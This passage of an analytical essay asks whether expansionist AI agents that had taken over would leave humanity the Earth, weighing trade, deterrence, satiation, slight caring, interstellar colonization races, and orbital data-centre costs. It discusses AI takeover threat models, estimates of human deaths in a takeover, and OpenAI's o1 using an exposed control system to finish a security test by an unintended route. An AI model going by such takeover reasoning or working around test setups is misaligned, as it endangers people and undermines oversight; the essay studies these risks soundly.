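People might pay for their sunlight through trade. Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the country that is faster at making both needs 26 hours, and the slower one needs 50. If the faster country makes all the buns and the slower one makes most of the hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

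This arithmetic assumes that the slower country will survive whatever happens. When cars replaced horses, horses could still do some work, but it wasn't always worth the cost of their hay. Yudkowsky also mentions the Europeans who reached the Americas. The land could be worth more to them than its inhabitants' labour, as in the earlier solar farm example.

Trade also depends on the buyer's alternatives. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if it were worth that much to him and he couldn't get one for less. An AI that could build a better worker with the sunlight a human worker needs would have no need to buy from people.

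The theory of comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee anyone a living. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that the theory shows that both sides gain from trade, but not how they divide the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the going wage may be too low to live on. Suppose a day's human work is worth one dollar to an AI, and a day's food costs five dollars because AI agents are bidding for the land needed to grow it. Both sides would gain from the trade, but the worker would starve because the wage wouldn't buy enough food.

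Noah Smith, whose proposal to develop space appeared earlier, has defended trade more carefully than most. In a 2024 email exchange published in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, the blogger Steve Newman asked him why an AI overlord interested only in output would keep people alive when it could use the same resources to build more chip factories. Smith replied that comparative advantage needs a constraint specific to one producer. Something has to limit how much computing power the AI can build, or it will use all the energy itself. If nature doesn't provide a limit, he said, governments could cap the energy that data centres use, or nationalise natural resources and share the income. Newman agreed, but didn't expect a serious natural limit.

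An expansionist makes this harder because it would try to remove any such limit, for example by moving to space.

Trade is therefore a good reason for an AI to deal with people whom it can't rob. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* reaches the same conclusion with an example in which people have little to sell except cat videos. Comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with them if guarantees already protect their property. Without such guarantees, comparative advantage doesn't make their property any safer, and the AI might try to seize their resources even with a one-in-50,000 chance of success. So the argument from trade can't support premise 5, that settled agents keep what they hold, because it depends on that premise.

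### Whether conflict costs too much

Many animals leave each other alone because fighting would do them more harm than good. A fox could probably kill a porcupine, but it can find easier prey. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* generalizes from cases like this, arguing that when agents with different goals each have some power, they overwhelmingly settle into one of three arrangements, none of which requires shared values: they become useful to each other, avoid conflict, or ignore each other.

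This reply is stronger than it may sound, because the defender only has to make Earth not worth taking, even if it couldn't win a fight. Earth has little to offer compared with the rest of the solar system. In the example, reducing the attacker's payoff by 12 points would be enough to protect Earth indefinitely.

Keeping Earth that hard to attack would be difficult. The porcupine's quills still work because foxes have not become much better at dealing with them, whereas an expansionist might grow for decades while Earth's defences stayed the same. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to *But why would the AI kill us*, thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, deterrence would protect people only early on. Defences on the ground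 would also do little to stop machines from blocking the sunlight unless they could reach those machines.

Christiano's estimate also weakens the argument that an AI would kill people to stop them building a rival superintelligence, because if people are that easy to contain, the AI wouldn't need to kill them. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought that an AI could keep several superintelligent police for every living human, and that the energy required would not be large compared with what those humans already use.

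A weaker AI, by contrast, might lose a fight with humans. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die as a by-product of industrial growth. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. On this view, people's ability to fight makes an attack less likely, but it also gives an AI that does attack a reason to finish quickly.

### Whether an AI might have enough

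Economists usually assume local nonsatiation, which means that some small change in what people have can always make them at least slightly better off. Smith doubts that this applies to an AI that can rewrite its own goals. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, he argues that such an AI could bring itself to a "bliss point", after which it would have no use for unlimited water, energy or land. He sees a mild version of this in people, whose consumption of goods levels off as their societies grow richer. They spend more on services instead, so each person puts less burden on natural resources.

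Suppose an expansionist agent wants only to build as many telescopes as possible. It would refuse a rewrite that left it perfectly content, because it could predict that it would then stop building telescopes, a terrible result by its present goal. Most parents would likewise refuse a pill that made them happy to neglect their children. Only an agent whose goal was its own satisfaction would have a clear reason to accept.

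Contentment might not be enough either, since an agent could go to great lengths to protect it, like the AI with the red car. Yudkowsky also points out that an agent with modest goals has no objection to building an ambitious servant if that is the easiest way to meet them. With such a servant, it might change the world more than an ambitious agent working alone.

His simpler objection is commercial. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies keep the AIs that persist at their tasks. His example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, which was taking a security test that required it to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed, and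 used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the hidden text.

That is good evidence of persistence but only weak evidence of an unlimited appetite, because the model was still doing the task it had been set and had no evident use for more resources afterwards. The commercial argument does not need every AI to have such an appetite, though. Smith's reply has to hold for every powerful AI that anyone builds, because a single exception could be enough to close the gap in the shell. Smith sounded less relaxed two months after that reply. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), he compared living alongside AI to sleeping next to a tiger.

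### Whether slight concern would be enough

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that an AI does need a reason to spare people, but a very small one would be enough. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The biomass is worth little, and keeping the planet habitable would mainly require the AI to expand more carefully, which he thought would delay it by about a month.

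A month's delay matters so little because the universe is so large. Suppose that an AI will eventually fill a sphere ten billion light-years in radius, expanding at nearly the speed of light. If it starts a month late, it loses a shell one light-month thick, about one part in 40 billion of the total volume.

Christiano argued that even faint preferences would outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, being kind to fictional characters and respecting gods they don't believe in. He thought a real AI's goals would probably be messy too, and that there are many ways it could care slightly about the civilization that built it. He also mentioned stranger incentives. People who had kept control of their own AI might simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward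 those that behaved kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a small reason to be kind.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that they would have such a motive and that it would be enough to stop industrial growth from killing most people at about 70 percent. But a small motive would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. Overall, he expects a takeover to kill about half of all people, with a 25 percent chance that it kills everyone. He makes clear that these are guesses, but they are far from the near-certain extinction that Yudkowsky expects.

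This reply is serious, and unlike the others, it could protect people permanently. As an AI grows, the Earth becomes a smaller share of what it owns, so it gives up proportionally less by sparing people. Even if the Earth offered a high return, an AI that cared enough about people would forgo it.

However, an AI that cares only slightly about people might save them without leaving them the Earth, and a partition requires both. Greenblatt points out that an AI might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter, because that takes fewer resources than preserving the planet. Keeping them only as computer simulations of their brains would take fewer still, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources or less.

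An AI might also care about something that only resembles people. *But why would the AI kill us* argues that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it care properly. Nate Soares, who wrote the post, told Christiano in a reply that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care about something rather like humans, but he expected it to improve on the original. He suggested that people who set out to preserve nature might similarly end up removing the suffering of wild animals and adjusting the rest to their own taste.

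A LessWrong comment, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, disputes the inference that an AI that cares slightly about something will give it a small share of its resources. An AI that would probably save the Earth if asked once may face that choice many times while carrying out a long plan, and each time it might choose something it cares about more. If it had a 99 percent chance of choosing the Earth on each of 1,000 independent occasions, the chance of choosing it every time would be about one in 23,000. The comment also notes that the AI might have equally slight preferences for doing something else with the planet, such as making it more beautiful by some standard that excludes people.

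The first objection applies mainly to agents that choose somewhat at random, since a more consistent agent could decide once and stick to its decision. The second applies to any agent, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that the preference for people is the stronger one.

Greenblatt adds two circumstances in which a real but slight concern would not be enough. An impatient AI might care much more about this month than about its share of the universe in a billion years. Or several AIs might be racing to expand, unable to agree on a slower pace. If two equal rivals each double in size every month and one waits a month to protect the Earth, it ends up half as large as the other, with a third of their combined resources instead of half. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, since AIs that all delay together lose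 almost nothing, but one that delays alone can lose the contest.

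## What a race for unclaimed territory selects for

A long race to expand also changes the colonists, because whoever spreads fastest founds most of the new colonies. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what kind of colonist this would eventually produce. He mainly wanted to know whether a wave of aliens could have passed our part of the galaxy without leaving obvious traces, but the same reasoning applies to AI agents that set out from Earth.

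Hanson's colonists travel as *seeds*, which land at *oases*, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Oases are places rich in resources, such as stars, with almost nothing in between. Nobody enforces property rights in an unoccupied oasis, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. The colonists can start with any mixture of goals. If each colony is free to act on its goals and pass them on, then after enough generations everyone at the front descends from the colonists that moved fastest.

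### The fastest speed a lineage can sustain

Suppose that a colony grows for s years and then launches seeds, which fly a distance x to the next oasis at speed v. One generation takes T = s + x/v years, ignoring the time a seed needs to stop, so the lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. If the colony launches N seeds, and it takes A launches to get one seed through the flight alive, each colony founds G = N/A new ones. Colonists at the leading edge follow the strategy that gives

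the largest x/T for which G ≥ 1

The condition G ≥ 1 means the lineage at least replaces itself. In the fastest strategy, G is exactly 1, so on average only one seed from each colony survives, however many the colony launches.

An illustrative colony shows why this wasteful-looking strategy wins. After 30 years, the colony launches 10,000 seeds at half the speed of light. The fraction that survives a flight of x light-years is e^(−0.1x), a loss of just under 10 percent per light-year. If the seeds head for oases 50 light-years away, 67 of them arrive, and the lineage advances at 50/130 = 0.385 of light speed. If the oases are 92 light-years away, only one seed arrives, but the lineage advances at 0.430 of light speed. Colonists who make short flights have far more descendants, but those descendants fall steadily further behind the lineage that makes long flights.

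Tougher seeds are therefore extremely valuable. If a better design halved the loss per light-year, 100 seeds would do as well over 92 light-years as 10,000 of the old design. Hanson calculates that, with a constant loss rate, a trillion ordinary seeds at the leading edge are worth only a million that are twice as hardy.

### When to leave home

The table compares three departure dates for the same illustrative colony, which could launch more seeds by waiting longer. In each case, the seeds travel x = 10 × ln N light-years, the farthest distance at which an average of one survives.

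| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Flight (light-years) | Years per generation | Speed of the wave (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 46 | 112 | 0.411 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 92 | 214 | 0.430 |
| 40 | 100,000 | 115 | 270 | 0.426 |

Year 30 is best. If w is the speed of the wave and μ is the loss rate (0.1 in this case), then

1/w = 1/v + μs/ln N

so the fastest wave comes from the departure date with the highest value of ln N/s, the colony's average growth rate since it landed. The number of seeds it can launch grows by an average of 36 percent a year over the first 30 years. Between years 20 and 30 it grows by 58 percent a year, which makes waiting worthwhile, but over the next ten years it grows by only 26 percent. The colonists leave when growth drops below its average so far, much as the marginal value theorem tells a blackbird to leave a bush.

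Hanson proves more generally that, with a constant loss rate, colonists at the leading edge do not launch until growth at their oasis has started to slow. He infers that such colonists would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here, which has sped up over history, began to slow.

This weakens the hope that expansionist AI agents would leave early. The Earth is part of the first oasis. If the number of seeds is proportional to the resources a colony has used, a colony that leaves in year 30 rather than year 20 uses a hundred times as much, and its wave is less than 5 percent faster. That is still enough to win, because the faster wave reaches a star 1,000 light-years away about a century sooner. Tipler expected AIs to leave the Earth for good. Hanson's racers might also leave for good, but only after using most of what could support rapid growth.

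The model doesn't show that colonists would use the Earth. A colony could do much of its growing with the solar system's asteroids and abundant sunlight. Selection also wouldn't have had time to act on the first colonists to leave. Hanson applies the result to them only so far as they already behave like the leading edge, perhaps because they want their descendants to stay competitive. His model also assumes fixed technology, whereas the first colonists would probably leave while rockets were still improving.

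### Behind the front

Most colonists end up behind the leading edge, because some seeds fly a little slower or launch a little later than others. Earlier arrivals have already taken the best oases, so later generations try poorer ones and stay longer at each, which puts them even further behind. But they inherited their goals from ancestors who won a race, so they still want to catch up. Hanson finds that if launching the main group of seeds slows growth at an oasis, the colonists who remain there want to leave as soon as they can.

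People in such a hurry have no use for slow investments. Collecting most of a star's light, or mining the star itself, might take too long to help anyone reach the front. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. This could explain why astronomers who examined 230 nearby sunlike stars found that surrounding matter blocked less than 1 percent of each star's light. It could also explain how a place like the Earth might remain untouched inside a region that colonists had already crossed.

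An untouched oasis in a quiet region resembles a partition, but its inhabitants would be safe only because of luck or poor resources. Neither protects the place where the wave started. Slower waves could also follow the first one and use what it left. If a second wave started at the same place and time but moved at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, it would always have covered about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

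Ten years later, Hanson described life on the frontier in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). He gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. The winners of such a long race would live more like wild animals or subsistence farmers than like idle gods with solar systems to play with, because every luxury would take away from growth or travel.

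The chapter also allows for colonists who give up the race. Once an oasis is far behind the front, its colonists can leave a few members there permanently while barely reducing the lineage's chances, so selection against doing this is weak. Those few could fill the whole region with settled colonies. Hanson assumes they could also keep it, because interstellar travel takes so much that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use more resources than the invader would gain, however patient the invader. Long-range weapons might destroy a colony but couldn't capture its resources.

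Hanson's colonization wave follows the ecologists' rule of pre-emption. The pioneers' descendants who choose to stay keep the settled regions, so the fast colonizers hold both the frontier and the land behind it. The hoped-for partition would require another group to take over behind the pioneers, as beeches do behind advancing birches in a wood, and in Hanson's wave no group does.

His reason for thinking that defence takes few resources also depends on distance. An invader from another star has to carry everything it needs across several light-years, whereas an expansionist that originated in the solar system is already close to the people it might want to displace. Even if the assumption holds between stars, it is no reason to think the Earth is safe from agents that started here.

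Hanson thinks that people could prevent the race, but only for a limited time. While the region near Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, later expeditions will be richer and better equipped, so they could overtake and overpower any colonists who broke the rules. That threat weakens as growth slows, and it disappears once enough independent colonists are far enough away. In his earlier model, slowing growth also prompts colonists to leave, so the threat would weaken just as they start to go.

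### Patient colonists

A 2012 reply to Hanson addresses how much an agent would lose by having better goals than speed. It describes two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people living rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. If the Eudaimonians stopped at each star to build a happy society, the Locusts would soon leave them behind. But the Eudaimonians could travel as fast as possible until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and build the societies afterwards.

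The only unavoidable disadvantage is having to carry instructions for what to do at the end. A self-copying probe already needs engines, shielding, star maps and factory designs. The extra instructions might add a billionth to its stored data and slow it by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the Locusts would gain a hundredth of a light-year, so at nearly the speed of light they would arrive less than four days earlier. Differences in the spacing of stars would affect arrival times much more.

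Even a difference of a trillionth would be decisive if the race never ended, because the Locusts would eventually surround the Eudaimonians and take everything beyond them. The expansion of the universe prevents this by carrying galaxies more than a few billion light-years away permanently out of reach. As the colonists approach that limit, burning resources for extra speed gains them less and less. Natural selection would also have less variation to act on than it does in animals, because computers can keep the colonists' instructions unchanged on the way by comparing copies and correcting errors.

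Hanson largely accepted this. He agreed that colonists who controlled much of the initial front could end up with much of the final territory if they competed as hard as everyone else and used each oasis only once it was too far behind the front to matter. But he thought this would require a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

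I find the reply convincing about the weight of the instructions, though the figure of a trillionth is a guess about machines that nobody has designed. I am less sure that billions of colonies would all keep postponing what they really wanted. The reply also assumes that goals can be sent as data. A civilization that insisted on bringing living people would be much slower.

The main lesson for the partition is that limited or gentle goals don't make an agent a slow colonizer. Bounded agents could spread about as fast as expansionists if they decided they had to, for example to stop a rival from surrounding them. The trade-off between colonizing and competing would then fail, because an agent that competes well at home could also colonize quickly.

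### A few long journeys

The selection Hanson describes needs many generations. At 92 light-years per flight, the colonists in the example would need more than a thousand generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. If probes could travel straight to distant galaxies and then spread out among the stars there, colonization might take only a few generations, which would leave little time for the first senders' goals to change.

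Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, modelled a race with long journeys like these, between groups whose technology has reached its limits. Each group can turn matter entirely into energy. If a fraction f of its mass becomes probes and it uses the rest to launch them, their speed is

v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Using half the mass as fuel gives 87 percent of light speed, using 90 percent gives 99.5 percent, and using 99 percent gives 99.995 percent. The last increase saves about five years on a journey of 1,000 light-years, but leaves only a tenth as much mass for probes.

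If both groups can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins everything by sending probes of the same mass to the same destinations slightly faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few good targets, but its rival would notice and do the same. The poorer group's best chances are secrecy, surprise and luck. Luck matters more near the speeds at which dust and radiation would destroy a probe, because neither group can go any faster and each extra probe only adds another chance of arriving first.

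Delaying a launch can also help a group arrive first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of the resources of a solar system launches at once for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group launching directly would take 361 years, but if it first collects resources from nearby stars, it can arrive after as little as 214 years. It beats the richer group if it spends between about 7 and 40 years collecting them. The richer group loses only because it made the mistake of not collecting those resources itself. Over a billion light-years, even a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay.

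Sandberg's racers therefore have a reason to use home resources heavily before they leave, even without a thousand generations of selection, because the racer that starts out richer than its rival wins. This could make an expansionist want whatever other expansionists and people own. An agent that could already convert the rest of the solar system would have little incentive to take the Earth, because the planet has only about three millionths of the system's mass. The incentive would be larger earlier on, when most of the factories and power stations the agent could use were still on Earth.

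Sandberg leaves theft out of the model by assuming that nobody can profit from taking claimed resources. A defender who could turn matter into energy could destroy its property rather than surrender it, so an invader seeking resources would use up more than it gained. People on Earth have no comparable way to make the planet worthless to an invader, and few would want to use one.

### How much the race would burn

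The title of Hanson's 1998 paper suggests that a race would consume most of the universe, but neither the paper nor the 2008 chapter estimates the fraction. All the starlight available during the race would be a tiny part of the light that stars will ever produce. Sandberg expected little waste, because colonists who harvest a sphere of space to power their probes need only a slightly larger sphere to go much faster. A probe whose energy of motion is about a hundred million times the energy stored in its mass would need a sphere with only 464 times the radius that a fairly ordinary fast probe needs. He made an exception for groups that keep gambling on a small chance of winning, and warned that colonists who lost contact before agreeing on ground rules could still waste a great deal.

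Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, reopened the argument in 2026 with *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. He argued that humans can protect their share of resources by copying a hostile AI's strategy only when one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. In a race that destroys resources, both sides can lose. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* contains the idea Dai was disputing. Under that idea, if the AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent, humans who can copy any strategy the AI uses might expect to end up with at least 99 percent of the universe.

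He gave an example in which the more considerate player loses without a fight. Player A can press a button that gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and otherwise ruins both players. If A passes, B gets a similar button. B cares only about winning, which it values at 3. A also values its own victory at 3, but it values B's victory at 2. On average, pressing is worth 1.8 to A, and passing is worth 1.2 because B will then press. Surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. In the same way, an agent that hated to see the universe wasted might give up territory to one that didn't mind.

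Ryan Greenblatt thought such waste unlikely. He believed that a small fraction of the available resources could send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more would not gain much territory. He added that he hadn't looked into it seriously. Dai answered that a group could send more ships instead of faster ones, and described two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each keeps whatever it doesn't spend, and wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the total spending:

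U_A = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B)

Here c_A and c_B are the amounts that A and B spend, measured in galaxies. In equilibrium each spends 0.25, half of what it has. They divide the new galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each, whereas they could have had 1 each by agreeing to spend almost nothing.

The size of this loss depends on the assumption that more spending always wins more territory. Suppose instead that spending beyond, say, 0.01 of a galaxy had no effect, because the probes were already as fast as they could be and extra ones didn't help. Each player would then spend 0.01 and finish with 0.99. Greenblatt and Dai disagree mainly about which case is closer to the truth, which depends on how quickly colonists can extract a star's energy and whether a larger fleet can take a contested system. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls the amount of waste "pretty unclear".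 It proposes putting a superintelligent AI on every probe to enforce property rights and rules against racing, since a response from the next galaxy could take millions of years.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), explains why the racers' goals matter even if physics favours burning resources to spread faster. Two agents that want to use resources for something else, whether happy lives or paperclips, both lose by burning them, so they have every reason to agree to slow down. Nobody can make that deal with a "locust", an agent that wants to burn resources to spread faster.

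Most expansionists needn't be locusts. An expansionist, as defined earlier, values having more resources, so it would prefer to save them if it could trust its rivals to do the same. But a long race without agreements to save resources would favour agents that cared more about spreading than about having resources. An expansionist willing to bargain at the start might have descendants that were not, unless it took steps to preserve its goals.

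### Toads, microbes and beetles

If a race favours speed above everything else, the winners might become weak in other ways, as premise 3 requires. Biologists can test this on a small scale at the edges of expanding populations.

Cane toads are the best-known example. Australians released them in north-eastern Queensland in 1935 in a failed attempt to control insect pests. According to *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (2016), the toads spread by 1 to 15 kilometres a year in the first decades, and the rate has since reached 55 to 60. Toads in long-settled areas move less than 10 metres on an average night, while those at the invasion front move more than 200.

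Much of this change seems to come from *spatial sorting*. The fastest toads reach new ground first, so they mostly breed with other fast toads, and their offspring start from the front. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (2021) notes that laboratory experiments have confirmed the process, but most field evidence is less direct. For *The accelerating anuran* (2020), researchers filmed toads hopping along a raceway. Toads from the front and from settled areas moved differently even when raised in captivity under the same conditions, so upbringing alone cannot explain the difference.

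Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, looked for a trade-off between this speed and reproduction. They dissected more than 1,200 toads from one area near Darwin over three years, starting three years after the first toads arrived. Toads with longer legs for their size tended to have smaller testes or ovaries for their weight. But the link was very weak, with leg length accounting for 0.8 percent of the variation in males and 1.6 percent in females.

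The population changed quickly. Less mobile toads became more common, with wider heads and, among females, shorter legs. Males developed rougher skin and other breeding features. No tagged toad stayed for more than a year, so later arrivals were replacing the pioneers. Average ovary size did not change significantly, and relative testis size rose and then fell. Kelehear and Shine could not tell how much of the change was genetic, because they did not raise the toads' offspring under controlled conditions.

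The replacement resembles beech following birch, except that it happens within one species. Kelehear and Shine suggest that small testes do a male little harm at the front, where he has few rivals, and more once the area fills up. That would be a competitive disadvantage, but they did not observe the males competing, and having small testes is not the same as losing a contest for territory.

Experiments with microbes allow more control. Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, let the single-celled *Tetrahymena* spread along a line of connected containers for 24 days, long enough for more than 100 doublings. By the end, cells at the front swam 30 percent faster than those in the settled part, and their dispersal rate had risen from under 1 percent to about 20 percent. The researchers then kept both groups in identical conditions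 for two days, after which about a quarter of the speed increase remained. They attributed this remainder to genetic change.

The faster cells seem to have become worse at feeding as they gained speed. The researchers fitted a model of the cells and the bacteria they ate, and found that cells from the front grew more slowly on the same amount of food. Yet the front populations became denser, because poor foragers leave more bacteria alive to reproduce, and the larger supply can feed more cells. The settled populations could live on less food and might well displace the front populations, so someone who only counted cells would probably misjudge which were the stronger competitors.

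*Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* (2017) describes a similar experiment with flour beetles. Researchers compared the front with the settled core and with "shuffled" populations, which they rearranged so that fast beetles could not gather at the front. After eight generations, the front beetles' descendants dispersed 92 percent more than those from the core and 35 percent more than those from the shuffled populations, though the second difference was uncertain and could have been zero. When crowded, all the groups dispersed about equally. The front beetles' growth rate was 9.9 percent lower than that of the shuffled ones (uncertainty range about 5 to 15 percent).

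Slower growth doesn't necessarily mean that the beetles traded reproduction for speed. *Evolution of reproductive life‐history and dispersal traits during the range expansion* (2022) explains that, in theory, reproduction at a front can improve, because fast breeders do well where there is plenty of room, or worsen through *expansion load*, a build-up of harmful mutations. Each new population starts from only a few individuals, and if they happen to carry a harmful mutation, all their descendants may inherit it.

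An AI agent that checked its copies against the original would avoid expansion load, so any weakness in the copies at its frontier would have to come from a trade-off. The toads and the microbes suggest that such trade-offs are common in animals and cells, because energy used for speed can't be used for something else. But none of these results comes from direct competition between the front and the core, and the measured disadvantages are mostly small compared with the gains in speed.

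A toad also has to live with the legs it grew, whereas a seed could carry designs for both fast machines and strong ones.

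## Today's frontiers: orbit, energy and new markets

Companies and governments decide where AI grows today, because they choose the sites, buy the chips and pay for the electricity. A plan to launch computers into orbit is therefore evidence about costs and incentives, not evidence that any AI wants to leave the Earth. Those costs and incentives bear on premise 2, that growth at the frontier yields more for the same effort. An AI agent that wanted to expand would at first face much the same launch prices, power prices and customer demand as companies do now.

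*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency, puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. That was 17 percent more than in 2024, and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent. The agency expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030. Almost all of today's demand comes from data centres on the ground.

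### Computers in orbit

Some orbits follow the line between day and night, where a satellite is in sunlight nearly all the time. It needs few batteries, and clouds never block its solar panels. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a panel there produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground, while Google's estimate is up to eight times.

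SpaceX has the largest plan. In January 2026, it applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, roughly 50 times the total number of satellites now in orbit. The FCC (2026) opened the application to public comment in February, but this did not authorize the satellites, as Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* notes. SpaceX's product page, *STARMIND*, describes a first model 70 metres wide that supplies its computers with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Channel Insider gives a width of 75 metres and a peak of 250 kilowatts, so the design may still be changing. On the product page, SpaceX expects mass production to begin in late 2027 at the earliest. Its prospectus for investors, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives 2028 as the earliest date for deployment.

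Starcloud, the startup that launched a standard Nvidia processor in 2025, wants 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts of computing. *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has booked 2027 launches for two of them, at 8 kilowatts each. Together they will use about as much power as a dozen American homes. *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (Boyle, 2026) reports that another prototype should go to lunar orbit in 2028.

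Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) describes a later design in which 81 satellites fly in a cluster two kilometres across, close enough to exchange huge amounts of data by laser. Forethought reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation already has 12 working satellites and has run a language model in orbit.

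### The price at which orbit wins

Forethought compared what one gigawatt of computing would cost over five years in different places. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter hardware.

| Site | Cost over five years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| Ground, own solar and gas | 36.8 |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery backup | 42.5 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 |
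| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 |

Chips cost $25.6 billion in every row. Everything else costs $12 billion at an ordinary site on the grid, so an orbital data centre is cheaper only if its costs other than chips are below $12 billion.

Launching computing hardware into orbit is still expensive. Launches cost about $1,500 per kilogram, and SpaceX's product page lists 70 kilowatts of computing per ton of satellite. At those figures, satellites with a gigawatt of computing would weigh about 14,300 tonnes and cost $21 billion to launch. At $100 per kilogram, launching them would cost $1.4 billion.

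Forethought concludes that orbital data centres would match the cost of ground-based ones at launch prices of about $100 per kilogram. Orbital solar power by itself would become competitive sooner, matching the cost of off-grid power on the ground at about $250 per kilogram. At $50, it would be cheaper than any current power source on Earth.

People often quote Google's forecast that launch prices will fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. According to The Day After AI's *Google Explores Space-Based AI with 81-Satellite Solar Clusters*, launching enough hardware at that price to supply one kilowatt would cost $810 to $7,500 per year of use, while American data centres spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt on electricity each year. The ranges overlap, but most of the orbital one is higher. *The $200/kg Threshold* stresses that Google does not claim orbital data centres would be cheaper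 than those on the ground at that launch price.

Whether launch prices fall far enough depends largely on Starship, SpaceX's new rocket. Forethought estimates $228 per kilogram if only the lower stage flies repeatedly, $93 if both stages fly ten times, and $51 if they fly 25 times. By August 2026, no upper stage had flown twice. As The Space Review notes, SpaceX has warned investors that delays to Starship would hold back orbital computing.

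Radiators for cooling would make up only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost if they perform as Forethought expects. It projects that lightweight carbon-fibre radiators will shed about 175 watts per kilogram, compared with 13 for those on the International Space Station. Nobody has flown such radiators at this scale, though, and using the space station's design instead could add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram.

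Repairs may be harder in orbit. In one large cluster on the ground, about 9 percent of the chips failed per year, and technicians replaced them. Without replacements, the same failure rate in orbit would remove 38 percent of the computing power within five years, and the panels and radiators that served the failed chips would go to waste.

The number of launches needed is also daunting. SpaceX's long-term goal is to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it estimates would mean lifting about a million tonnes annually. By March 2026, it had launched 7,400 tonnes in total. Current US approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt according to Forethought. In Forethought's slow scenario, about 4 gigawatts reach orbit in 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running by the end of 2030. Forethought thinks orbit probably won't hold a meaningful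 share of computing before 2030 but could take much of the new construction later that decade.

Premise 2 is therefore false for orbital computing at today's prices, but it could become true within a decade even if AI systems' goals stay the same.

### Would orbit relieve the Earth?

SpaceX's prospectus presents orbital computing as a way to keep AI from causing "terrestrial resource depletion and instability". Beals also mentions a smaller impact on Earth's resources. A data centre in orbit needs no river water or farmland and doesn't compete with households for electricity. Moving data centres to orbit is Smith's proposal on a small scale, with companies rather than AI agents doing the moving.

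Whether putting data centres in orbit relieves pressure on the ground depends on what limits growth. Suppose chip factories can supply 30 gigawatts of new data centres a year, but power grids can connect only 20. If the other 10 go into orbit, the grids still connect 20, so nothing changes on the ground. If the grids could connect all 30, every gigawatt in orbit would mean one fewer on Earth. Both limits matter now. Waiting times for a grid connection reach five years in many American regions, and the IEA expects a shortage of a type of memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027.

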